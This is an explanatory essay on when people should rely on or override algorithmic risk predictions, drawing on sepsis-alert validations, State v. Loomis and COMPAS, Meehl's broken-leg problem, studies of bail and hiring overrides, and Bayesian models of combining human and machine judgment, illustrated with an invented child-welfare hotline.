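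University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic's developers identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model could therefore score well by recognising patients whom doctors had already begun to treat. The Michigan team used a stricter definition and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from changing what counted as success, and less from differences in Michigan's patients.

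At other hospitals, the same software's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site.

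The new version's scores still meant different things in different places. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the alert had to be set at a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With those cut-offs, between 13 and 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. The study also had a selective labels problem. Its definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered tests and antibiotics, so it left out patients whose sepsis went untreated. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

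### One family, many groups

Even with perfect records, an agency has to choose which past cases to compare a family with. For a flagged family new to the agency, the chance of serious harm is 14 percent. But suppose the caller was a doctor, and 45 percent of flagged referrals from doctors involve serious harm, far above the threshold. Only three past flagged referrals were made by doctors about new families, too few to give a useful rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. One person belongs to many groups with different rates, and the rates alone do not determine which group to use.

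Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, gives an example in which 52 percent of released offenders with low activity in a certain brain region were re-arrested within four years, compared with 31 percent of those with high activity. He asks what we should then think about a newly released offender with low activity. If we know only his brain scan result, 52 percent seems a fair estimate of his risk of re-arrest. But he also has an age, a criminal record and perhaps a job waiting, and each of these puts him in another group.

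Dawid also tries the other direction, starting with risks for individuals and requiring them to match what happens in groups. This gives essentially one correct figure for each person, but only relative to a particular body of information, and usually nobody can calculate it. The hotline machine's figure is relative to the agency's records, so a worker who has also heard the caller can reasonably arrive at a different figure without either being a mistake.

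### Does a group's rate apply to one person?

Some critics argue that a group's rate has almost no use in judging one member. Hart, Michie and Cooke made a statistical case for this in 2007, using data from the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts violent offenders into nine categories. In the fifth category, 41 of 116 people (35 percent) had committed further violence, with a confidence interval of 27 to 44 percent. The researchers then entered a sample size of one into the same formula, to represent a single offender, and got an interval of 3 to 91 percent. They concluded that the results for individuals were "virtually meaningless".

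Imrey and Dawid (2015) reply in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* that this calculation is an error. The formula shows how precisely a sample estimates the rate in the group it came from. A sample of one person contains either one reoffender or none, so it cannot have a reoffending rate of 35 percent. Reducing the sample size does not turn an estimate about a group into an estimate about a person.

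They also show that data of this kind can't reveal how much risk varies within a group. Suppose 60 percent of a group will reoffend. Every member might have a 60 percent risk, or 60 percent of them might be certain to reoffend and the rest certain not to. In both cases, if researchers pick two members at random, there is a 36 percent chance that both reoffend, a 48 percent chance that only one does, and a 16 percent chance that neither does. Telling the two cases apart would require repeatedly observing whether the same people reoffend.

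A critic could take this as a concession, since it means that nobody can measure an offender's own risk. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, answers that people usually assess risks to decide what to do, and the group's rate is useful for that. He imagines two sisters betting on pennies drawn from nine jars, with results that match the nine categories of offender. One jar has produced 19 pennies from the Denver mint in 111 draws. The next penny either is from Denver or isn't, but a sister who knew nothing else would be foolish to pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is, since a fair price would be about 17 cents.

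Imrey and Dawid have the stronger argument. The 37 percent figure for the 215 flagged families might mean that all of them have the same risk, or that harm is certain in 80 and impossible in 135. A worker who knows only that the machine flagged a family has the same reason to investigate either way. The difference affects how much the worker could learn by asking more questions.

They accept in their reply that a risk score may rest on too few cases, may not suit a different community and may go out of date. They also accept that a society might care about more than accuracy, and might think a statistic about other people is a poor basis for deciding what happens to a particular person. Hart, Michie and Cooke's intervals do not strengthen this moral objection.

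### Guarantees that hold only on average

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching a guarantee to predictions. It produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one. For a hotline, the set might contain "harm", "no harm" or both. An analyst takes past cases that the model did not learn from, measures how far its predictions were from the truth, and makes the sets just large enough to include the right answer in, say, 90 percent of cases. If new cases come from the same population, their sets will also include the right answer at least 90 percent of the time on average. This guarantee is "distribution-free", meaning it holds whatever pattern the data follow.

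A worker would like the guarantee to hold for the family on the phone. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain that an exact guarantee for each individual is impossible without assumptions about the population. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) explains that when people differ on a continuous scale, such as income, a method that provided this guarantee without such assumptions would have to give trivial prediction sets, such as a forecast that a family either will or will not come to harm.

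So this average, like the 37 percent figure for flags, can hide a difference between families the agency knows and new ones. The sets might be right for 760 of 800 known families but only 140 of 200 new ones, which is 900 in 1,000 and still meets the 90 percent guarantee. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) confirms that the usual guarantee allows this imbalance, and that analysts can provide a separate guarantee for a large group chosen in advance. An agency could reasonably ask for one covering new families. It can't have one for every combination of features, so a worker who reads "90 percent guaranteed" still has to ask which families the figure describes.

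### What Wisconsin's judges must be told

Courts have had to decide how much of this a judge needs to know. In the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the defendant had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the risk tool from the Broward County dispute, rated him high-risk, and the sentencing judge gave this as one reason for refusing probation. Loomis argued that a score based on group data violated his right to an individualised sentence.

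The court upheld the sentence, partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But it ruled that judges may not use COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. Judges must also give reasons for the sentence that don't depend on the score.

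The court required written warnings in any pre-sentence report that includes a COMPAS score. One warning is that the tool compares defendants with a national sample, that nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and that such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change. Another is that the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. The others are that the formula is secret, that the scores may be unfair to minorities, and that the tool's makers did not design it for sentencing.

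Loomis's expert witness, David Thompson, objected to showing judges the scores at all. He testified that a judge doesn't know whether the comparison group comes from Wisconsin, New York or California. The court also quoted legal scholar Cecelia Klingele, who warned that officials are likely to misuse these tools unless they fully understand the tools' limits.

The warnings give judges only part of that understanding. A judge who reads that nobody has checked the tool in Wisconsin learns that the score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction, so can't work out a better probability. General warnings about AI error had mixed results in Vicente and Matute's experiments, and the warnings here may do no better. The one about group data is probably the least helpful, because it applies to every risk estimate and doesn't help a judge decide when to depart from one. The one about the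 national sample at least identifies missing evidence that the state can collect, and the court said that this warning should be removed or revised once someone completes a Wisconsin study.

### Questions to ask about the training sample

A judge, doctor or hotline worker can't investigate all of this during a case, but whoever supplies the machine should be able to answer these questions in advance:

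- Where and when did the cases behind the error rates occur, and has anyone tested the machine here since?
- How common is the outcome here, compared with those cases?
- How many of the past cases were like this one, and how many of them had the outcome?
- Whose outcomes are missing from the records, and what decision caused the gap?
- What event did the records count as the outcome, and how could it differ from the harm that matters?

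## When does a feature of the case justify overriding the machine?

Even a machine with well-tested error rates can be wrong about a case because it lacks a fact that only the person using it has seen. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula puts the chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90 percent. Then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would now disregard the formula. Broken legs are so rare that the data used to build it probably contained no examples, so its makers had no way to account for them.

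A "broken leg" is a fact about the present case that the machine did not receive or could not have learned to use. A hotline worker may hear several things in one call that seem to qualify, but most of them probably don't, and Meehl doubted that people could reliably tell the difference.

### The case for almost never overriding

Meehl argued in his book that simple formulas usually predict what people will do at least as well as trained clinicians. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled the studies of human health and behaviour that had compared the two. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. The philosophers Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, base a "Golden Rule" on findings like these. They hold that,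 on problems of social prediction, a formula is at least as reliable as a human expert with the same evidence, and usually more reliable.

In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl argued that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so they make more wrong corrections than right ones.

Suppose the cinema formula makes 1,000 predictions and gets 900 right, and that 10 of its 100 mistakes involve broken legs. Someone who overrides it only for the broken legs will get 910 right. But someone who also overrides it in 50 other cases, because the professor looked tired or had a cold, will spoil about 45 correct predictions and fix about five wrong ones. That leaves about 870 right, fewer than the 900 the formula gets without any overrides.

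People also make exceptions inconsistently. A worker may treat a caller's hesitation as a sign of malice one day and of fear the next, while a formula gives it the same weight every time.

### What a formula leaves out

The Golden Rule applies only when the person and the formula use the same evidence. Someone who has heard about the broken leg has more evidence than the formula uses, so the studies behind the rule don't show that this person should defer to the formula.

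Adding a variable for broken legs to the formula would not solve the problem, because the professor might also be in quarantine, at a funeral or under arrest. Each of these events is too rare for anyone to estimate its effect from past cases, and nobody could list all such events in advance. A larger training sample or a system that reads case notes would capture more of them, but neither would include what a caller said a minute ago.

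Meehl accepted that a real broken leg justifies overruling the formula. The dispute is therefore about how often people are right when they think they have found one. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI advice to judges, distinguishes two kinds of extra information a judge may have. One is relevant information missing from the data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. The other is noise, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own tiredness. The two can be hard to separate in practice, because judges often infer remorse from demeanour.

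### Four questions to ask before an override

A worker who is about to override the machine's estimate can ask:

1. Did the machine lack this fact?
2. Is the fact's link to the outcome strong and well supported?
3. Is the fact too rare for the machine to have learned from it?
4. Would I give it the same weight if it pointed the other way?

If the machine had the fact and enough past cases to learn from, its estimate already takes the fact into account, and a worker who adjusts for it will count it twice. An override is therefore justified only if the answer is yes to either the first or the third question, and yes to both of the others.

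A fact's rarity also affects what evidence can support the link. No agency has statistics on cinema visits by people with broken legs, but everybody knows enough about broken legs not to need them. If a fact turns up in every tenth call, the agency can check its own records to see how much it matters, and those records are much better evidence than a worker's hunch.

Workers at the invented hotline override the machine in two cases. In the first, a nurse calls about a family that the machine has not flagged. She says the mother's new partner moved in on Saturday, and that a court in another state once convicted him of seriously injuring a child. She names the court, and the worker confirms the conviction and sends an investigator. In the second, a neighbour reports that children in a flagged family are often alone in the evenings, but adds that the parents are polite and keep a tidy house.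 The worker decides they sound like decent people and closes the referral.

| | New partner with a conviction | Polite parents, tidy house |
|---|---|---|
| Did the machine lack the fact? | Yes, the agency's records cover one state and don't list him | Yes |
| Is the link strong and well supported? | Yes, and the worker has checked the conviction | No, people who hurt children can also be polite and tidy |
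| Is it too rare to have learned from? | Yes | No |
| Same weight the other way? | Yes, news that such a man had moved out would be just as reassuring | No, an untidy house would not have led the worker to investigate an unflagged family |

The first override is justified if the news raises the risk from 2.5 percent, the figure for a typical unflagged family, to above the threshold of 16.7 percent, which it very probably does. The second would be justified only if the tidy house lowered the risk from 37 percent to below 16.7 percent, which it can't do. The worker's answer to the fourth question suggests that the tidy house was an excuse for a decision already made.

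Overrides like the second one increase total harm when they become a habit. Suppose workers close 60 of the 215 flagged referrals because of favourable impressions unrelated to the risk. About 22 of those referrals will involve serious harm, as in any random 60 flagged referrals. The agency avoids 38 needless investigations but misses 22 more children. Counting each miss as 5 needless investigations, the total weighted harm rises from 235 to 307. Closing the 60 referrals would reduce the total only if fewer than 10 of them involved serious harm.

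These questions concern only overrides that dispute the machine's estimate, not those made for other reasons, such as a recent visit to the family.

### Why overrides are hard to score

Because of the selective labels problem, an agency can't judge its workers' overrides just by counting how many turned out well. It can check the overrides that led to an investigation, but not those that closed a flagged referral. Similarly, a court can check only the overrides that released someone.

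Even the outcomes an agency does see may be too rare for it to learn much about one worker. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a county where 3 percent of children investigated by child protection entered foster care within 90 days. At that rate, if a worker investigated 100 children on their own initiative, about three would enter foster care, and chance alone could easily make that one or six.

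The visible outcomes can also mislead. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. Defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be rearrested than those released in line with it. This doesn't show that the judges were wrong. They may have picked the safest people from a risky group, and the algorithm might have done worse if it had had to release the same number. When the researchers filled in the missing outcomes with the best and worst possibilities, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 percent.

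### Judges who override bail recommendations

Angelova and colleagues narrowed that range by using the fact that the city assigned judges to defendants almost at random. Judges worked rotating shifts, so they all saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone, and their cases show what happens when people whom a stricter judge would have detained are released.

For each possible cut-off on the algorithm's risk score, the researchers took all the defendants at or below it. They plotted each judge's release rate for this group against the share of those released who missed court or were rearrested. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the whole group. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that judges would not count as less accurate just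 because they were more lenient.

The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain. At their existing release rates, their decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15 percent. The researchers estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a margin of error of about 12 points. They also estimate that 69 percent did worse than random release would have, but the margin of error is about 28 points, so the true share could be under half.

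The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is harder than usual to explain the result by saying they were pursuing some other goal. The results were similar when the researchers counted only new arrests, counted only missed court dates, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. The researchers divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and had similar experience and politics, although former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group. They also used the facts available to the algorithm in nearly the same way. For each group, a model that predicted the judges' decisions from those facts alone did slightly worse than the algorithm. The stronger judges did better than the model of their decisions,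 and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The difference in performance seems to come from how the judges used information that the algorithm did not have.

The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing than the stronger judges to release people with warning signs that did predict it, such as a court officer's note that the defendant posed a threat to others. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

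The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant before them. After they handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate barely changed after such cases. The earlier case is not a fact about the current defendant, so it fails the four-question test at the outset.

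These comparisons are only suggestive, because the stronger group was loosely defined as any judge with more than a 10 percent chance of doing better than the algorithm. But skill seemed to persist, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too.

Judges had little chance to discover a broken leg in this setting. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video, lasted less than five minutes and rarely included any questions from the judge. The result is therefore strong evidence against overrides based on impressions from a file, but weaker evidence about overrides by a worker who has spent ten minutes questioning a caller.

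### Call workers shown the wrong score

A software fault at Allegheny County's hotline provides some evidence about workers like that. After the county introduced its tool in August 2016, the system sometimes entered zeros in place of the correct values from a family's records, so workers saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with what workers did in 11,802 referrals up to December 2017.

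Workers often acted as if they had seen the correct score. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those where the correct score was higher, and around 30 percent of the others. At the time, the highest-risk referrals carried the label "mandatory screen-in", although workers could close them with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66 percent of all referrals with this label, but 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake.

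These workers were paying attention to the tool. They investigated 58 percent of the referrals that deserved the label before the tool arrived and 71 percent afterwards. The pattern alone would not show this, because the correct score and a worker's own judgment both draw on the family's records, so a worker who ignored the tool completely would produce a similar pattern.

The investigators' findings also support the workers' judgment. When a displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families it investigated, compared with 15 percent for other families with scores in that range. These figures cover only families that investigators visited, so they can't show how many children the workers missed.

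The workers succeeded partly because they could look up the information the tool had got wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these workers had learned the job before there was a score, and that people hired later might not do as well. The study is good evidence that experienced staff with access to the records can catch a machine's faulty inputs. It doesn't test whether they can improve on a correctly calculated score, which is what someone claiming to have found a broken leg is trying to do.

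Workers were also better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Except at the very top of the scale, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with similar but correct scores. Missing a child in danger may well be worse than making a needless visit, but the threshold for action should account for that. If workers also look harder for reasons to raise a risk estimate than to lower it, they count the same concern twice, the mistake the fourth question is meant to catch.

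*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study by Sele and Chugunova in which people overseeing an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

### Hiring against the test

Employers can see how the people they hire turn out, which makes some overrides easier to check. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs. The firms wanted workers to stay, because training was costly and half of them left within about 99 days. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred.

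The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one from the same pool went unhired. They divided each manager's exceptions by the largest number possible, given who had applied and how many people the manager needed. Across 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, the average rate was 22 percent. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, or about 10 percentage points, the workers hired stayed in the job for 6 to 7 percent less time.

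A manager who makes many exceptions might just have had weak applicants. To test this, the researchers compared applicants whom a manager passed over one month and who were hired later with the people hired ahead of them. If the exceptions were good, the people hired first should have stayed longer. Instead, passed-over greens stayed 14 percent longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12 percent longer than those reds. Passed-over greens also stayed 4 percent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could be due to chance.

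The firms' records did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been second choices after a green applicant said no. The result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where second choices are less likely. The managers also did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers. In the firms that measured output per hour, the researchers found no sign that exceptions were associated with higher productivity.

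Findings from other fields are mixed. Angelova and colleagues describe two studies of departures from written medical guidelines, which raise the same problem as overriding a machine. In one, differences in how much patients stood to benefit could not explain most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In the other, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they knew more. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) reports suggestive evidence that students did better because their college advisers used their own judgment alongside an algorithm. For the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges often override risk tools and that there is little evidence on when this helps.

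### Reasons that have nothing to do with the case

Some overrides depend on how the decision will affect the person who makes it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 percent. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation not only informs judges but also changes the consequences they face for a decision. Judges who release someone can presumably share the blame if it goes wrong,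 but only if they followed the algorithm's advice rather than overriding it.

Overrides may also be limited, because supervisors tolerate only so many or because there are few places to offer. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how someone should use a fixed number of them. A person should override only if the gain today is larger than the expected gain from saving the override for later. Suppose a worker has one override and two cases left. If half of all cases offer no gain and the other half offer an average gain of 10, saving the override has an expected gain of 5, so the worker should use it today only for a gain of more than 5.

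When more cases are still to come, the best strategy depends on how much the gains from overriding vary. If they are all similar, waiting brings little advantage and the worker should use overrides early. If most are small but a few are enormous, as with broken legs, the worker should save overrides for the enormous ones.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers could depart from the usual rule for assigning housing. Overrides towards a type of housing rose just after places in it became free, as the model predicts. They were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. That timing could be due to staffing and intake schedules, or to caseworkers using up their overrides before the most serious cases arrived.

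## How should the two judgments be combined?

A worker who has information that the machine didn't have still must decide how much it should change the probability. The standard method is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the number of cases that have an outcome with the number that don't. At the invented hotline, 100 referrals involve serious harm and 900 don't, so the odds of serious harm are 1 to 9 before anyone looks at a flag.

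With two pieces of evidence, the rule is:

final odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the flag × likelihood ratio of the person's own evidence, given the flag

The likelihood ratio for a piece of evidence is its frequency among harmful cases divided by its frequency among harmless ones. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of harm, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The machine flags 80 percent of harmful referrals and 15 percent of harmless ones, so the ratio for a flag is 80 ÷ 15, or 5.33. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 5.33 gives 5.33 to 9, which is a probability of 37 percent, the same figure as before.

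Now suppose a health department visitor who checks on families with babies saw this flagged family last week and tells the hotline worker that the visit was reassuring. The worker thinks about 20 percent of flagged families with a child in serious danger would make such a good impression, compared with 80 percent of other flagged families. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/4, and the odds fall to 1.33 to 9, a probability of 13 percent. That is below the agency's threshold of 16.7 percent, so the worker should close the referral.

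The worker doesn't need an exact ratio. A threshold of 16.7 percent equals odds of 1 to 5. To bring a flagged family below that threshold, the worker's evidence must be about three times as common among harmless flagged families as among harmful ones. An unflagged family starts at odds of 20 to 765, so evidence for investigating must be nearly eight times as common among harmful unflagged families as among harmless ones. Most small impressions from a phone call are much weaker than either ratio requires.

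### Evidence the machine has already used

The rule uses the ratio of the person's evidence "given the flag" because the machine may have relied on some of the same evidence. Suppose the home visitor entered some of her findings, such as the baby's weight and the appointments the parents had kept, in a database that the machine reads. The entries were good, but the machine flagged the family anyway, so something else in the records must have looked worrying. Good entries are therefore a weaker sign of safety among flagged families than among families in general.

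In the simplest case, the details the visitor recorded are no sign of safety once the worker has seen the flag. The only new evidence is what the visitor didn't record, such as how the parents behaved towards the baby. If that evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1/2, the odds become 2.67 to 9, or 23 percent, and the worker should send an investigator.

The family, the visit and the flag are the same in both versions, but the right decision reverses because in the second version the machine had already used half of the good news from the visit. A worker who counts the whole visit as new evidence will arrive at 13 percent and close a referral that the agency's threshold requires it to investigate. This mistake of treating two judgments as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence is called correlation neglect.

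Correlation neglect can also make people too confident when two judgments agree. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a machine each flag 70 percent of the people who have it and 1 percent of those who don't. After a flag from either one alone, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5 percent. If both flag the patient using separate evidence, the chance is 83.1 percent.

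The jump is easier to understand with counts. Among a million people, 1,000 have the disease and 999,000 do not. The doctor flags 700 of the sick people and 9,990 of the healthy ones. The machine then flags 490 of those 700, but only about 100 of the 9,990. If treatment is worthwhile only when the disease is more likely than not, two independent flags together are enough to justify it, but neither flag is enough on its own.

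If the doctor and the machine instead looked at the same scan and reacted to the same features, they would flag the same people. The second flag would add no information, and the chance would still be 6.5 percent. A doctor who mistook the second flag for independent confirmation would believe the chance was 83 percent.

### Why useful advice can make a decision worse

Amin and colleagues have built a general model of this problem. They define the value of a piece of information as the most it could reduce a person's expected losses if the person used it perfectly. For a machine that advises someone, the relevant value is what its advice adds to the information the person already has. They show that:

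benefit of the advice = value the machine adds − penalty for combining badly

The penalty measures how far the person's decisions fall short of the best ones possible with the same information. The equation is exact when the loss is the squared error, and for some other common measures of loss. The added value can't be negative, because a perfect decision-maker could always ignore the advice. But the penalty can be larger than the added value, and then the person would have done better without the machine.

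A very accurate machine may add little value. Its summary of an X-ray that an expert has already read could help a novice a great deal but be almost useless to the expert. Improving the machine's accuracy won't change this if it only gets better at detecting what the expert already sees.

To measure how much the two share, the model imagines that the world contains many small cues. Each cue is an equally noisy and independent reading of some quantity, such as the number of days a patient will spend in hospital. The person averages the cues they have, and the machine averages its own. The overlap coefficient is then:

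overlap = the machine's cues that the person already has ÷ all the machine's cues

Amin and colleagues assume that the person knows how accurate each of the two averages is but treats them as independent, so the shared cues count twice. Suppose a person has 60 cues and already has two thirds of the machine's cues, whatever their number. On a scale where the average squared error is 100 for an estimate made without any cues, it is 50 for this person working alone. The paper's formulas then give the following errors for three machines:

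| Machine's cues | Cues the person already has | Person alone | Machine alone | Both, with shared cues counted twice | Both, weighed perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 50 | 66.7 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 48.1 | 45.5 |
| 72 | 48 | 50 | 45.5 | 46.9 | 43.8 |

The weakest machine has ten cues that are new to the person, and weighing its advice perfectly would reduce the error by 1.7 points. But counting the other 20 cues twice adds 2.4 points, so the person ends up slightly less accurate than without the advice. The 60-cue machine adds enough new evidence to outweigh the double-counting. With the 72-cue machine, the person still benefits from the advice but does worse than the machine would alone.

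What happens as the machine improves depends on the overlap:

- **Low overlap (below 50 percent):** Even a weak machine helps, because most of its cues are new to the person. Once the machine is strong enough, it does better alone than the person does with its advice.
- **Middle overlap (from 50 percent to a higher bound):** A weak machine makes the person's decisions worse, a better one improves them, and a very good one does best alone. The three machines in the table show this pattern.
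- **High overlap (above that bound):** The person with advice never does better than both the person alone and the machine alone. The person should decide alone until the machine has as much evidence as they do, and after that the machine should.

The bound is 75 percent for the person in the table, and it would be higher for someone with more evidence of their own.

In this model, a person who weighed the advice perfectly would never do better by handing the decision to the machine, so the case for automation rests entirely on people's mistakes in combining evidence. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "inevitable" as machines improve, unless people get better at using them. This conclusion holds only if the machine can keep finding new cues and if accuracy is all that matters in choosing who decides.

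Overlap should stay roughly constant while a machine improves using the same kinds of data, since its new cues come from the same pool as its old ones. Overlap can change when the machine gets a new source of data. If the hotline's machine began reading transcripts of calls, it would probably become more accurate, but it would also share much more of the worker's evidence. A worker who still treated the call as independent evidence could then make worse decisions with the more accurate machine than with the old one.

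The paper contains no data on real decisions, and nobody can yet look up the overlap coefficient for a hotline. The 50 percent cut-off also depends on the model's assumptions, including that errors follow a bell curve and that the person ignores the overlap completely. Experiments, including some with radiologists, do support the assumption that people double-count.

### When nobody knows how good the machine is

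Someone who asks a chatbot a new kind of question usually has no error rates to put into the formula. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study what such a person can be sure of gaining. In the paper, this person knows how accurate their own judgment is and can see how closely the machine's answers match theirs, since asking the machine more questions is easy. The person doesn't know how closely those answers match the truth, because finding out could require, for example, an expensive experiment.

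The person wants a rule for using the machine that does no worse than ignoring it at every level of reliability they consider possible, and does better at one or more of those levels.

Whether such a rule exists depends mainly on how the person's errors are related to the machine's. If the machine tends to guess too low when the person guesses too high, or if their errors are unrelated, the person only needs to believe that the machine's answers tend to rise with the true value by at least some known minimum amount.

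Under the rule, the person uses their own estimate to predict the machine's answer. They then move their estimate by a small fixed fraction of the difference between the machine's actual answer and that prediction. The fraction is small enough to be safe even if the machine is as poor as they think it could be.

A guarantee is harder to get when the person and the machine tend to make the same mistakes, because their agreement could mean either that both are right or that both are wrong in the same way. Byun and Wilder prove that a safe rule of this kind then exists only if:

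shared error < the machine's minimum link with the truth × the share of variation in the person's judgments that is error

The more error the person and the machine share, the better the machine must be, or the worse the person, for the machine's advice to be safe to use. A skilled person may therefore have no safe way to use a machine even when its answers contain new information. If they knew exactly how good the machine was, any new information in its answers would be useful.

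For a yes-or-no decision, their rule overrules the person only when that is the better choice even under the most pessimistic assumptions. A hotline worker could apply the same idea to a machine that nobody has tested. Suppose the worker is confident that a flag has a likelihood ratio of at least 2, even after allowing for any overlap. If the call alone suggests a 12 percent risk, the flag raises it to at least 21 percent, so the worker should investigate. If the call suggests 5 percent, the worker can be confident only that the risk is at least 9.5 percent, and so should close the referral. But if the true ratio is 5.33, the risk in the second case is 22 percent, and closing the referral may leave a child in danger whom a tested machine might have helped to find.

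Byun and Wilder also compared people's errors with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.96 on a set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. A correlation of 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Some shared error is unavoidable in forecasting, because an event that nobody could foresee makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

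The researchers tried prompts designed to make the models' errors less like people's. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task produced a negative correlation between the two sets of errors. That prompt asked for contrarian reasoning about the experiments. The combined predictions then had about 6 percent less squared error than the best predictions based on human judgment alone.

### Should an adviser's verdict replace your own reasons?

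Philosophers have a related dispute about how to treat experts. Linda Zagzebski holds that when you recognise someone as an authority on a question, their verdict should replace your own reasons for or against an answer. You still have those reasons, but you don't weigh them against the verdict. Philosophers call this preemption. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) says she aims to defend believing on authority against the modern assumption that each person is their own ultimate authority.

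The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an adviser is right more often than you are, and you give its verdict extra weight without always following it. When you agree with the adviser, you are wrong as often as it is, but when you still disagree, you are wrong as often as you were before, which is more often than the adviser. So you would do better to follow it every time.

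Zagzebski supports this with experiments on guessing which of two lights will flash. If the green light flashes 75 percent of the time, people tend to guess green 75 percent of the time, which makes them right in about 62.5 percent of cases. Rats choose green every time and are right in 75 percent.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, argues that an expert's word is evidence to weigh with everything else you know, much as a jury weighs expert testimony. She points out that you could match the rats by giving the expert's word so much weight that it always outweighs your other reasons, without setting those reasons aside. You could even do better than the rats by following the expert except when you know the expert is wrong. Preemption also makes it hard to explain how you could recognise an absurd verdict. If a doctor told you to take 4,000 pills an hour, you would need your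 other knowledge about pills to see the mistake.

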